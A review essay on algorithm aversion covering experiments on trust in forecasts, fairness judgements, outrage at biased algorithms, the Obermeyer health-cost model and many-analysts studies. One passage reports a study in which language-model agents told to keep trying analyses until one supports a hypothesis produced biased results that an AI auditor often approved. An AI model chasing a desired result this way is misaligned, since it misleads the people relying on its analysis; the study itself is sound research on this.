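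After 20 practice rounds, people chose whether to use the model's forecast or their own in a paid round. Only 36% chose the model when it was always off by one, compared with 51% when it was sometimes perfect. Their own practice forecasts were off by 1.77 on average, and only 11 of the 501 participants had beaten the model. Making the model sometimes perfect therefore raised its use by 15 percentage points, but something else must explain why most of the other 49% still turned it down.

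People's preference for exact predictions has limits. In another of Dietvorst's experiments, participants chose between a model that was always off by one and a model that was exactly right in two rounds out of ten but off by four or eight in the rest. Both paid the same on average, but 92% chose the model that was always off by one. In a third experiment, 87% chose a model that was exactly right in six rounds out of nine but made some large errors, even though the bonus scheme penalised large errors heavily. That choice cost them only about six cents on an expected bonus of just over a dollar, so it doesn't show that they would give up much accuracy for exact predictions when more money was at stake.

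The 2015 results also fit this account poorly. Participants who had watched both forecasters thought the model was slightly more likely to make a very close forecast, so if a very close forecast was all they wanted, more of them should have chosen the model.

People may turn down a better forecast because they don't compare it with their own. Chicago Booth describes another study in which people stuck with human forecasting after learning that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgement as the default, so they ask whether the algorithm is good enough when they should ask whether it is better than the alternative, and they never put their own forecasts through the same test.

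Fenneman and colleagues found two reasons why people avoid investing with an algorithm. Their participants played four investment games of 24 rounds, two with a human fund manager and two with an algorithm, with almost identical returns. In each round, participants forecast the fund's return and then decided whether to invest. Some avoided the algorithm because they expected lower returns from it. Others required a higher expected return from an algorithm than from a person before they would invest. These tendencies were uncorrelated, so showing people that an algorithm performs well may persuade those who expected poor results but not those with a higher standard. The standard was lower among participants whose first manager was an algorithm, which suggests that it depends partly on what people are used to.

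### Tasks and cases that seem to need a person

Another explanation is that trust depends on the task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) argue that people trust algorithms with objective tasks but think subjective ones require human qualities that algorithms lack. People are less willing to trust an algorithm to recognise humour or plan a wedding, according to a summary in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023).

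People who know nothing about an algorithm's performance have to guess how good it is, which makes their rejection of it hard to interpret. They may reject it as a judge of jokes because they dislike the idea of a machine judging humour, or because they expect it to judge badly. The second reason would have been sensible in 2019. Logg and colleagues' dating experiment and Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis also count against a general rule.

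Mok and colleagues therefore also gave people information about performance. Participants saw profiles of loan applicants, each with an assessment of the risk that the applicant would not repay and the actual outcome. Some participants read that a statistical model had made the assessments, and others read that a human analyst had. The assessments were otherwise identical. The researchers also varied whether the errors were biased against women.

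Participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret than the analyst. The gap appeared after a single mistake, and biased mistakes tended to widen it. Participants judged a biased analyst about as favourably as an unbiased model, so calling the assessor a "model" lowered its ratings about as much as a bias against women did. Assessing a loan is a numerical task, so people's reluctance to let machines handle feelings can't explain this result. But participants were only rating the assessor, and none of their own decisions depended on it. As the previous section explained, such attitudes are a poor predictor of which forecast someone will use.

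Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) concluded that patients resist medical AI because they believe it overlooks what is unique about them. A patient might accept that a program diagnoses 90% of people correctly and still expect to be in the other 10%. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that people who wanted individual treatment preferred humans even when AI seemed more capable.

Pezzo and Beckstead replied in 2020 that patients prefer AI to a human provider if the AI is better. They objected that researchers too often present aversion as though better performance could never outweigh it. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, add that some experiments favoured the human by giving people unequal information about the human and the algorithm.

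The belief that a case is an exception is sometimes correct. A patient with one kidney is a broken-leg case for a dosage formula that assumes two. But everyone is unusual in some way, and most of those differences are irrelevant to the forecast. Even when a difference matters, a doctor who has never seen a similar case may not know how much to adjust the dose.

### Familiar minds and unfamiliar machines

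People often complain that they can't see how an algorithm reached its answer, though the same is usually true of a judge or doctor. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), argue that people only think they understand the human better. They tested this by asking people to explain how the decision works, which tends to reveal how little they know.

In each of three experiments, about 400 people rated their understanding of a human's or an algorithm's decisions, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). Half of them had to explain the decision process in detail before giving their rating.

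| Decision | Human, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| A job applicant's video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| A diagnosis from a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

When people rated their understanding straight away, they rated it 1.4 to 1.8 points higher for the human's decisions than for the algorithm's. After they tried to explain the decisions, the gap was only 0.2 to 0.8 points, so most of the apparent difference in understanding was an illusion.

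Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would decide and assume that a human expert does much the same. In one experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, and told others that it is very difficult. This changed how much participants overestimated their understanding of a judge, but had no clear effect for an algorithm. In another experiment, people who first described how they differed from a radiologist overestimated their understanding of the radiologist much less. Their rating of their own understanding fell by 0.36 points when they had to explain the diagnosis, compared with 1.06 points for people who had not done this exercise. The exercise had no clear effect for an algorithm.

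These experiments give good evidence that the illusion exists, but weaker evidence that it leads people to reject better forecasts. They mainly measured people's feeling of understanding. An additional experiment linked the illusion to greater trust in human decisions, but people can trust a recruiter more without turning down a model with a better record. Bonezzi and colleagues also note that the effect could reverse. If people know that they would be biased in a recruiter's place, they may assume that the recruiter is biased too, and prefer the algorithm.

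In *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025) presented scenarios to 1,921 people in 20 countries. People with better statistical literacy trusted algorithms more for familiar, low-stakes uses, but less when the stakes were high. The researchers' examples of low-stakes uses include choosing music or a restaurant, and their high-stakes examples include hiring and criminal justice. If ignorance of how algorithms work were the main reason for distrust, people who know more statistics should trust algorithms more in both cases. Whether people could get an explanation of the algorithm made no apparent difference to their trust.

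The study can't show that learning statistics causes either change, since people who know more statistics differ from others in many ways. It also measured trust only in imagined situations. Still, its result doesn't fit well with the idea that distrust comes mostly from ignorance. Someone who understands statistics knows that a model can be right on average and wrong about many individuals, and those errors matter more when the model is used to decide a prison sentence than when it is used to recommend a song.

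The time a prediction takes also affects how people judge it. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. People thought an algorithm's prediction was less accurate, and were less willing to rely on it, when the algorithm took longer to produce it, but they thought a person's prediction was more accurate when the person took longer.

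Participants took slowness as a sign of effort whether a person or an algorithm made the prediction. But they thought that prediction was hard for people, so effort should improve the result, and easy for algorithms, so they didn't see effort as a sign of quality. This explains why a delay doesn't make an algorithm's prediction seem better, but not why it makes the prediction seem worse. Perhaps a delay also makes people suspect a fault. The experiments predate AI forecasters that spend minutes searching for news and comparing several forecasts, and people who use these forecasters may have learned to see a delay differently.

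### Blame, status and control

Professionals have more to consider than accuracy. Work by Shaffer and others suggests that a doctor who relies on a program may look less competent. If the program is wrong, she may have to explain why she believed it. Her own mistakes may be easier to defend, even if she makes more of them than the program does.

Fear of blame doesn't always turn people against algorithms, however. A manager who has to dismiss someone may be glad to say that the software made the choice. People can also discount an algorithm's forecasts when they have no professional reputation to protect. *Blame the Machine?*, a paper on software in personnel management, describes an experiment with 130 graduate business students. The students thought a share-price forecast was less accurate when the researchers attributed it to an algorithm than when they attributed it to a person.

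Concern for status may explain why experts, such as the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study, resist advice from any source, but it explains less well why they would resist algorithms in particular. An expert who accepts a formula's answer may seem to admit that their years of experience add nothing, but accepting a stranger's answer can be just as uncomfortable.

Some forecasters follow a model but change its numbers slightly. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites work by Fildes and colleagues, who attributed the resulting loss of accuracy partly to optimism and partly to small adjustments that forecasters make so that the forecast feels like their own. Other researchers think that forecasters see patterns in random variation and adjust the model to fit them. These explanations are hard to distinguish using only the forecasts, because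 someone who wants ownership and someone who sees a false pattern may make the same change.

People may turn down a better forecast because they want some control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, and that how much they could adjust them made little difference. This suggests that people didn't want control only to correct the algorithm's errors, because then they would have cared more about how large a correction they could make.

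Schaap and Bosse tested how much people will give up for control. Across three experiments, 841 people compared descriptions of human and algorithmic agents that offered different amounts of control and different benefits in decisions about money or romance. Both control and benefits affected people's choices, and their relative importance depended on the kind of decision. The researchers found little sign that people rejected algorithms by default. People who seem to distrust an algorithm may therefore sometimes be reluctant to hand over the decision to anyone, human or not.

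### When can it be sensible to refuse the better forecast?

In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) distinguish two kinds of aversion. Some people prefer human judgement even though algorithms do better, while others have a "softer" aversion and prefer human judgement without clear evidence about which is better. This suggests testing a person's reasons by asking whether those reasons would still matter if the person had a long record of both forecasters' results on similar cases.

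Several of the reasons in this section do not justify turning down a forecast from an algorithm with a better record. Feeling that one understands the human expert and thinking that the algorithm is slow are only rough clues to accuracy, and a good record makes them unnecessary. The record already includes the algorithm's past mistakes, so someone who marks it down again for a memorable one counts that mistake twice. Feeling that one's own case is unusual is also a poor reason, unless the person can name a difference that should change the forecast.

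Preferring the forecaster who is most often exactly right can be sensible when a near miss is worth nothing, as in a contest that gives a prize only for guessing the exact score of a football match. A shop that orders stock from a sales forecast should usually care about the size of the errors, because being out by 500 units costs more than being out by 50.

Blame is harder to classify, because a doctor who ignores a good program to protect her reputation may be acting sensibly for herself even though her patients get worse predictions. The mistake is in how her hospital or the public assigns blame, and showing her the program's record won't change that. Wanting control can be a good reason to turn down a better forecast. An investor may reasonably accept a slightly lower return to make her own decisions, as long as she knows roughly what it costs her.

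People can reasonably want someone to answer for a decision even when the model's record is excellent. Mok and colleagues point out that people judge a decision by the process as well as the result, including whether they can challenge it. A rejected borrower can ask a loan analyst for reasons, point out that the bank has the wrong income on file, and complain if nobody corrects it. But the analyst can respond to all of this without making the forecast herself. She can use the model's estimate, check the facts that went into it and take responsibility for the decision. If the borrower insists that she ignore the model, he gets a less accurate forecast without making her any more answerable, unless the model is so opaque that she can't explain the decision.

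## Does knowing who built a model change how far people trust it?

Knowing who built a model affects how people judge it, mainly when the model has treated someone badly. Researchers have barely tested whether this knowledge also changes how far people rely on the model's forecasts.

Participants in most experiments on algorithm aversion learn little about who built the model. In the 2015 business-school experiment, everyone read that "thoughtful analysts" had built it, so the results can't show whether a less flattering description would have put people off. The experiments that do vary the builders mostly measure how fair an algorithm seems or how angry people are with it, rather than whether they trust its predictions. A careful young man may think an insurer's model is unfair because it raises his premium, but still believe it is right about how often young men crash.

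### An in-house team or an outside company

Wang, Harper and Zhu ran one of the most direct tests in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020). They recruited 590 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid online tasks, and analysed 579 workers' answers. The workers read that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who receives a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. They therefore believed they had something to gain or lose.

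Each participant read a description that the researchers had put together at random:

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Who built the algorithm | computer scientists in the organisation; the same with other Mechanical Turk staff; an outside company that specialises in assessing applicants |
| Where its rules came from | machine learning on the organisation's data; rules that in-house experts provided |
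| What the public could see | the variables, the method and tests of accuracy; nothing |
| Who made the decision | the algorithm alone; staff who considered its result case by case |
| Error rates | about 6% for every group; or unequal rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women |

Participants had to pass a short quiz on the description before continuing. They then learned whether the algorithm had given them the qualification. The researchers had actually drawn the results at random, which they disclosed at the end.

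The researchers measured perceived fairness by averaging people's responses to six statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Two of the statements were that the process would make mistakes and that it would lead to great hiring decisions, so the score partly reflects how well people expected the algorithm to work. But nobody had to decide whether to use its output.

On average, participants' fairness ratings did not clearly differ by who had built the algorithm, whether its rules came from experts or data, whether details were published, or whether staff reviewed the results. Together, these features explained less than 1% of the variance in perceived fairness. Participants' own results mattered much more. Those who failed rated the algorithm about one point less fair than those who passed, while unequal error rates lowered the rating by 0.4 points.

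Who built the algorithm is therefore unlikely to have a large average effect, but it could have a small one. Participants rated the in-house computer scientists' algorithm 0.13 points fairer than the outside company's, with a standard error of 0.14, so the true difference could plausibly be from −0.14 to 0.40. For machine learning compared with expert rules, the range is −0.08 to 0.36.

The averages also don't show how much the effect of unequal error rates depended on who built the algorithm. Unequal error rates lowered perceived fairness by about one point when the outside company had built it, according to the published regression, but had almost no effect when in-house computer scientists had built it, with or without other staff.

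The same regression implies that participants rated the outside company's algorithm about 0.4 points fairer than the in-house computer scientists' when error rates were equal, and about 0.6 points less fair when error rates were unequal. These differences nearly cancel out, so the builders seem unimportant on average.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people assume an in-house team might have a good reason for unequal error rates, such as keeping overall accuracy high, but worry that an outside company might not care about the workers' interests. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it, and it doesn't explain why the outside company did better when error rates were equal. Perhaps participants thought a specialist company would be more competent. The researchers had predicted only average effects of the development process, and this result came from one of several combinations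 they examined. It is too strong to dismiss easily as chance, but someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

Wang and colleagues also worry that their descriptions were too weak to affect people's judgements. Participants may not have believed the descriptions or known what to conclude from them. One participant wrote that the process needed human oversight to be fairer. Another thought it was reasonably fair because no Amazon employee could introduce human error. If some people think human involvement makes an algorithm fairer and others think the reverse, the average effect can be close to zero even though both groups care about it.

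### Anger at a biased algorithm

People judge a harmful act partly by its motive, and an algorithm doesn't seem to have one. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of reactions to sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. They also gave companies less credit for reducing inequality when an algorithm did it than when employees did.

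People tend to be less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible than when a person is. Researchers call this the algorithmic outrage deficit, though the difference can be fairly small. In one study, 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies read about either a recruiter or a program that marked down any résumé containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Their average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 6.60 for the recruiter and 6.16 for the program.

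A hiring algorithm can discriminate whether or not its programmers intend it to. A programmer might deliberately write a rule that gives women lower scores, but an algorithm can also learn from recruiters' biased choices or from records that reflect unfair treatment. For example, if women leave a company sooner because their managers are sexist, an algorithm may learn to score women as likely to leave. People outside the company usually can't tell what caused the discrimination, so they may guess from what they know about the programmers.

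Bigman and colleagues tested this in their sixth study. Participants in the United States and Canada imagined that either a human recruiter or a program called CompNet had discriminated against women while recruiting for Amazon. Of those told about CompNet, some learned nothing about its programmers. Others read that it came from a company founded and run by men and known for hostility to women, where 95% of programmers were men and men earned more than women. The rest read that the company was founded and run by women, had equal numbers of male and female programmers, and paid both the same.

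The researchers analysed the answers of 783 people, who rated how far prejudice had motivated the recruiter or program and how outraged they were by its behaviour:

| Who discriminated | Prejudiced motive (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiter | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from the sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, nothing said about its programmers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

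The algorithm did the same thing in every case, but people were 0.87 points more outraged when its programmers worked for the sexist company than when they worked for the egalitarian one. With sexist programmers, the algorithm caused about as much outrage as the human recruiter. Compared with no information, the egalitarian reputation reduced outrage by 0.56 points and the sexist one increased it by 0.31. Outrage was already high without that information, which left less room for it to rise.

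The difference between the recruiter and the unexplained algorithm was not statistically significant among the first 480 participants, but became so after the researchers registered a plan to recruit another 480 and added them. Adding participants after looking at the results makes a false positive more likely, so this comparison needs some caution. The difference between the two companies is much too large to be explained this way.

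It is less clear what participants were angry about. The researchers acknowledge a possible halo effect, in which a person's impression of one thing affects their judgement of another. Participants may have let their anger at the sexist company affect their answers about CompNet, without believing that the company's programmers had put their prejudice into the algorithm. Someone who reacts this way might still expect the company's other forecasts to be accurate.

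Lower outrage does not mean greater trust. In the loan experiment by Mok and colleagues, people thought identical assessments were less fair when they came from a model than when they came from an analyst. *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, a doctoral thesis by Demirdag (2022), reports a similar contrast in four studies with 3,121 participants. People thought algorithms' decisions were less biased than humans' but trusted them less and were less satisfied with them. Demirdag attributes this to people's appreciation of human emotion outweighing their dislike of human bias. She found limits to this effect in tasks where emotion matters little, such as handling data.

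Some studies have found that people who know more about how algorithms are made are less suspicious of them, even though they know how many choices the builders make. The Norwegian employees who said they knew more about AI were, if anything, less outraged by the program's discrimination, though this result was borderline. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, participants with low computer literacy rated the algorithm 0.29 points less fair than those with high literacy did. Wang and colleagues also cite a survey in which more undergraduates favoured algorithms over judges in criminal justice after an hour-long class on algorithmic fairness.

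These results all concern attitudes, and most are only correlations. The students may have become more aware of judges' errors and biases rather than more confident in the people who build algorithms. In Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues' survey, people with better statistical literacy trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, so we can't assume that technical knowledge generally makes people more trusting.

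### An algorithm that has learned from its user

Besides the people who write the program, those whose past decisions a model learns from also shape its output, often without knowing it. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) studied how people judge an algorithm that has learned from their own decisions.

*Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?* (Callahan, 2024) describes the first of nine experiments. Participants saw made-up Airbnb listings, each with an average star rating and a host's name typical of either Black or white Americans, and rated how likely they were to rent each one. The researchers then explained that a host's race might bias such ratings, and asked participants how likely it was, from 1 to 7, that bias had influenced a particular set of ratings.

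Some participants saw their own ratings under their own name. Others saw their own ratings but believed they came from an algorithm or another person. Another group saw the ratings of a real algorithm based on their preferences. People found more bias in the ratings they attributed to an algorithm than in those they knew were their own, even when the ratings were identical. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the experiment with age, gender and attractiveness, and when they gave participants an incentive to report their true beliefs. More than 6,000 people took part in the nine experiments.

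The researchers measured perceived bias, not trust. Participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in an algorithm's, so the results aren't evidence of a special suspicion of algorithms. They saw less bias only in their own decisions, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Morewedge thinks it arises because people judge others by the outcome but can look back through their own reasoning and find an innocent explanation. The blind spot resembles the overconfidence that leads people to choose their own estimates over a model's.

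In the last experiment, participants could correct ratings for bias. They were more likely to correct ratings they attributed to an algorithm than ones they knew to be their own, and their corrections reduced the actual bias. A manager reviewing a hiring model's output may therefore notice a pattern she would miss in her own decisions. But she would make a mistake if she then rejected the model and went back to making the same biased decisions herself.

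### A model that colleagues helped to build

People may find it easier to follow a model if they know and respect some of its builders. The best-known evidence comes from Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment there that measured how often allocators accepted an algorithm's recommendations, which is a measure of reliance that the experiments on fairness and outrage lacked.

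Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, describes the two algorithms. For half of the decisions, allocators got recommendations from a weighted moving average of the last three weeks' sales. Suppose the most recent week has a weight of 0.5 and the earlier two have 0.3 and 0.2. If a store sold 12 handbags last week, 4 the week before and 5 before that, the average is

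0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2

An allocator can easily see that most of this figure comes from last week's 12 sales. If she remembers that one customer bought six bags, she may decide that 8.2 is too high and send fewer.

For the other half, allocators got recommendations from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays. They couldn't easily see how the model reached its answers. Both algorithms made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

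Employees accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning model than from the simple algorithm, even though they could understand the simple one. To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom used the algorithms to make decisions. The allocators often made up stories to explain the simple algorithm's recommendations, then used those stories as reasons to overrule it. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower sales.

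The interviews also suggested that allocators trusted the machine-learning model because they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues call this social proofing, in which people who are uncertain look to others who may know more. These colleagues knew the allocators' business. Following a model for this reason can be sensible, because a colleague who has tested it for months may have noticed if it repeatedly sent products to the wrong places.

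However, the experiment doesn't show that colleagues' involvement made the difference. The two models it compared also differed in other ways, including their complexity and the data they used. Colleagues were involved in building the machine-learning model, and no group used the same model built without them. Allocators might have accepted its recommendations just as often if strangers had built it. They may have had fewer reasons to overrule it because it already took holidays and promotions into account.

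The interviews help explain what the allocators were thinking, but there were only ten, and people don't always know why they acted as they did. To separate the possible causes, the company could give all the allocators the same model and tell only a random half that colleagues had worked on it. Brown advises companies to involve respected employees in development. That may be good advice, since employees can catch errors, but there is only weak evidence that their involvement makes other employees more willing to follow the model.

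### A model that includes the user's own forecast

Another way to involve people is to use their forecasts in the model. Kohei Kawaguchi tried this in a field experiment with a company that runs drinks machines in and around Tokyo, and also measured reliance on the algorithm. The algorithm chose the products for each machine every week, using what it had learned from earlier sales, according to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2023). In a simulation, it could increase the company's revenue.

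*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, by Kawaguchi, reports that workers who stocked vending machines were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice, even though they had an incentive to increase sales. They became more willing when the algorithm took their own forecasts into account. In the 2018 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its answers afterwards. Kawaguchi's result suggests that letting people contribute before the algorithm answers can also help.

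But workers may follow such an algorithm more often without trusting it more. Including their forecasts can bring its advice closer to what they would have done anyway. Suppose a worker has to choose between iced coffee and green tea for the last slot in a machine:

| Expected weekly sales | Iced coffee | Green tea | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's forecast | 40 | 30 | coffee |
| Algorithm's forecast | 28 | 32 | tea |
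| Average of the two | 34 | 31 | coffee |

The worker would reject the algorithm's original advice and accept the new advice, but would choose coffee in both cases. To show that participation increases reliance, researchers would need to look at cases where the combined forecast still disagrees with the worker's. The average could also be more accurate than either forecast alone, which would justify greater reliance even if participation had no psychological effect.

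Workers can also reject the algorithm's advice without distrusting it. According to HKUST (2022), the workers said their main reason for not following it was the extra work. Someone who expects tea to sell slightly better may still decide that it isn't worth changing what is in the machine. Telling workers more about the algorithm's builders would not address that reason.

Kawaguchi's workers also followed the advice more when sales were more volatile, though this comparison was not part of the randomised experiment. DeStefano and colleagues found that allocators often accepted the machine-learning model when they felt very uncertain. Dietvorst and Bharti's laboratory participants, by contrast, chose their own forecasts more often as uncertainty increased. The field studies don't overturn the laboratory result, but people may behave differently at work, where they know the product and have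 to justify their decisions to a manager.

### The effect on reliance is still mostly untested

Only the two workplace experiments recorded whether people followed a model's advice, and neither changed the information about its builders while keeping everything else the same. The advice was about what to stock, which depends on the sales forecast and on other things, such as how much work a change involves. Wang and colleagues and Bigman and colleagues varied the builders directly, but they measured fairness and outrage, and their participants didn't have to decide how much weight to give a forecast.

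Researchers could fill this gap with the weight-guessing task that Logg and colleagues used. Everyone would see the same photograph and the same estimate from an algorithm. A random half would read that university statisticians built the algorithm, and the other half would read that a company selling diet pills built it. The difference in weight of advice between the two groups would show how much the builders mattered. If weight of advice had a standard deviation of 0.35, the researchers would need about 770 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. The experiment would be large but affordable to run online.

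It would be useful to show some participants the algorithm's past errors first. If information about the builders works like the prior beliefs in Antoniou's model, it should matter less once people have seen the algorithm's record. But participants in Wang and colleagues' study seem to have used this information to interpret the record, and judged unequal error rates much more harshly when an outside company was responsible. If people treat forecasting errors the same way, a model from a distrusted company could lose more users after a mistake than an equally accurate model from a trusted one.

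## Is it reasonable to doubt a model because people made it?

It isn't reasonable to doubt a model only because people made it, since people made the accurate models as well as the useless ones. Specific facts about how people made a model can sometimes help show which kind it is, especially when nobody independent has tested it.

The argument for doubt usually goes like this:

1. People chose what the model predicts, the records behind it and the rules for using it.
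2. People make mistakes, and some of them gain from a particular result.
3. The model therefore contains their mistakes and favours their interests.
4. So people should trust it less, or trust a human expert instead.

The best-known slogan for this argument comes from the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who called models "opinions embedded in mathematics" in her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. She is right that people make choices when they build models, and there is good evidence that competent people choose differently. But this doesn't mean that a model repeats all its builders' errors, or that an expert working without it would make fewer.

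### Where judgement enters a model

Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial model. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one model's inputs and scores, along with the patients' later outcomes. American hospitals use the model to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

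The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Nobody can look that up in a record, so the builders assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and used medical spending as a proxy for need. Spending was a defensible target because insurers record it precisely, sicker people generally cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money.

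Hospitals and doctors spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A model that predicts costs correctly therefore gives Black patients scores that are too low for how ill they are. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

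To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
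| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The three groups differ by only a few percentage points in how much cost and illness they account for, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles. A better-known figure from the study, a rise in that share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation in which the researchers took the original model's selections and replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until both races were equally ill at the cut-off.

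The builders also chose the data and variables. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, so an illness that no doctor had diagnosed would not appear. The builders left out race, but that didn't prevent the bias, which came from what the model was built to predict.

Builders also decide how heavily to penalise each kind of error. If they choose squared error, a few very expensive patients can strongly affect a cost model.

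Then someone has to choose a threshold. This hospital automatically selected the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%. For a model that gives probabilities, the usual rule is to act when

risk > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If missing a patient is nine times as bad as wasting a place on the programme, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If only three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. Two hospitals that weigh these errors differently could therefore treat different people even if they agreed about every patient's risk.

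The last choice is how to test the model. It looked fair when tested against the next year's costs, since Black patients in the top 5% of scores cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The gap appeared only when the researchers compared scores with health. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated ten widely used models, including this one, but it could not have found the problem because it also measured accuracy by cost, the target the builders had chosen.

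The people who doubted this model had good reason to, but the study gives little support for relying on human judgement instead. Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, so the doctors corrected at most a small part of the bias. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

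The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to have the model predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. This one change corrected most of the error for every patient at once, which nobody could do for the separate habits of thousands of doctors.

### The same data and different answers

"Many-analysts" studies give the same data and question to many research teams, and they show how often capable people make choices that lead to different answers. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. The estimates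 ranged from slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test, and no two teams analysed the scans the same way. Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. About a quarter of the teams' statistical models indicated that it does, about a sixth indicated the opposite, and the rest showed no clear effect.

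Researchers disagree about whether the analysts' opinions caused these differences. Bertran and colleagues write that prior beliefs were not strongly associated with results in the football and immigration studies. But *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that in the immigration study, researchers opposed to immigration tended to conclude that it reduces support for welfare, while those in favour tended to conclude the opposite. Even a strong association wouldn't prove that opinions were responsible, because the researchers weren't randomly assigned their opinions.

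Bertran and colleagues randomly assigned opinions to AI systems. Programs built on four language models carried out complete analyses of three datasets, including the football data. Some instructions described the hypothesis neutrally, some called it implausible or plausible, and others told the programs to look for supporting results. The most extreme version encouraged them to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis. An AI auditor then checked all 4,946 runs and rejected about a third.

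The most extreme instructions raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points compared with the sceptical instructions, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most extreme instructions and 21% of the sceptical ones, but the instructions still affected the results that passed. So a competent reviewer can approve every step of an analysis without noticing that someone chose the steps to get a particular answer. The auditor was one of the four language models, which makes its approval weaker evidence than a human expert's would be.

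Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, however, programs with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions in four fields, so the size of this effect remains uncertain. Some variation has nothing to do with opinions, since *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found different results between runs with identical settings, though only on one task.

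Publishing a list of choices may not be enough to reveal such problems. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from the analyses did not fit their prepared list of choices, and in one example an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

These studies are good evidence that reasonable choices can change a result, but weaker evidence against predictive models. The teams were estimating effects, such as the influence of skin colour on red cards, and nobody can look up the true effect to see which team was right, but a forecast of which patients will return to hospital can be checked within weeks. Teams can also disagree about how much each factor matters and still make similar predictions, as the success of Dawes's crude formulas suggests.

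### A model can be better than the expert it copies

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed that a model that learned only from an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert, so models do not simply inherit human errors.

Suppose a tutor forecasts six students' final marks from a first-term test. She expects better test results to lead to better marks, but she is inconsistent, and gives different forecasts to students with the same test result. A regression on her forecasts alone, with no information about the real marks, gives

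forecast = 18 + 0.7 × test result

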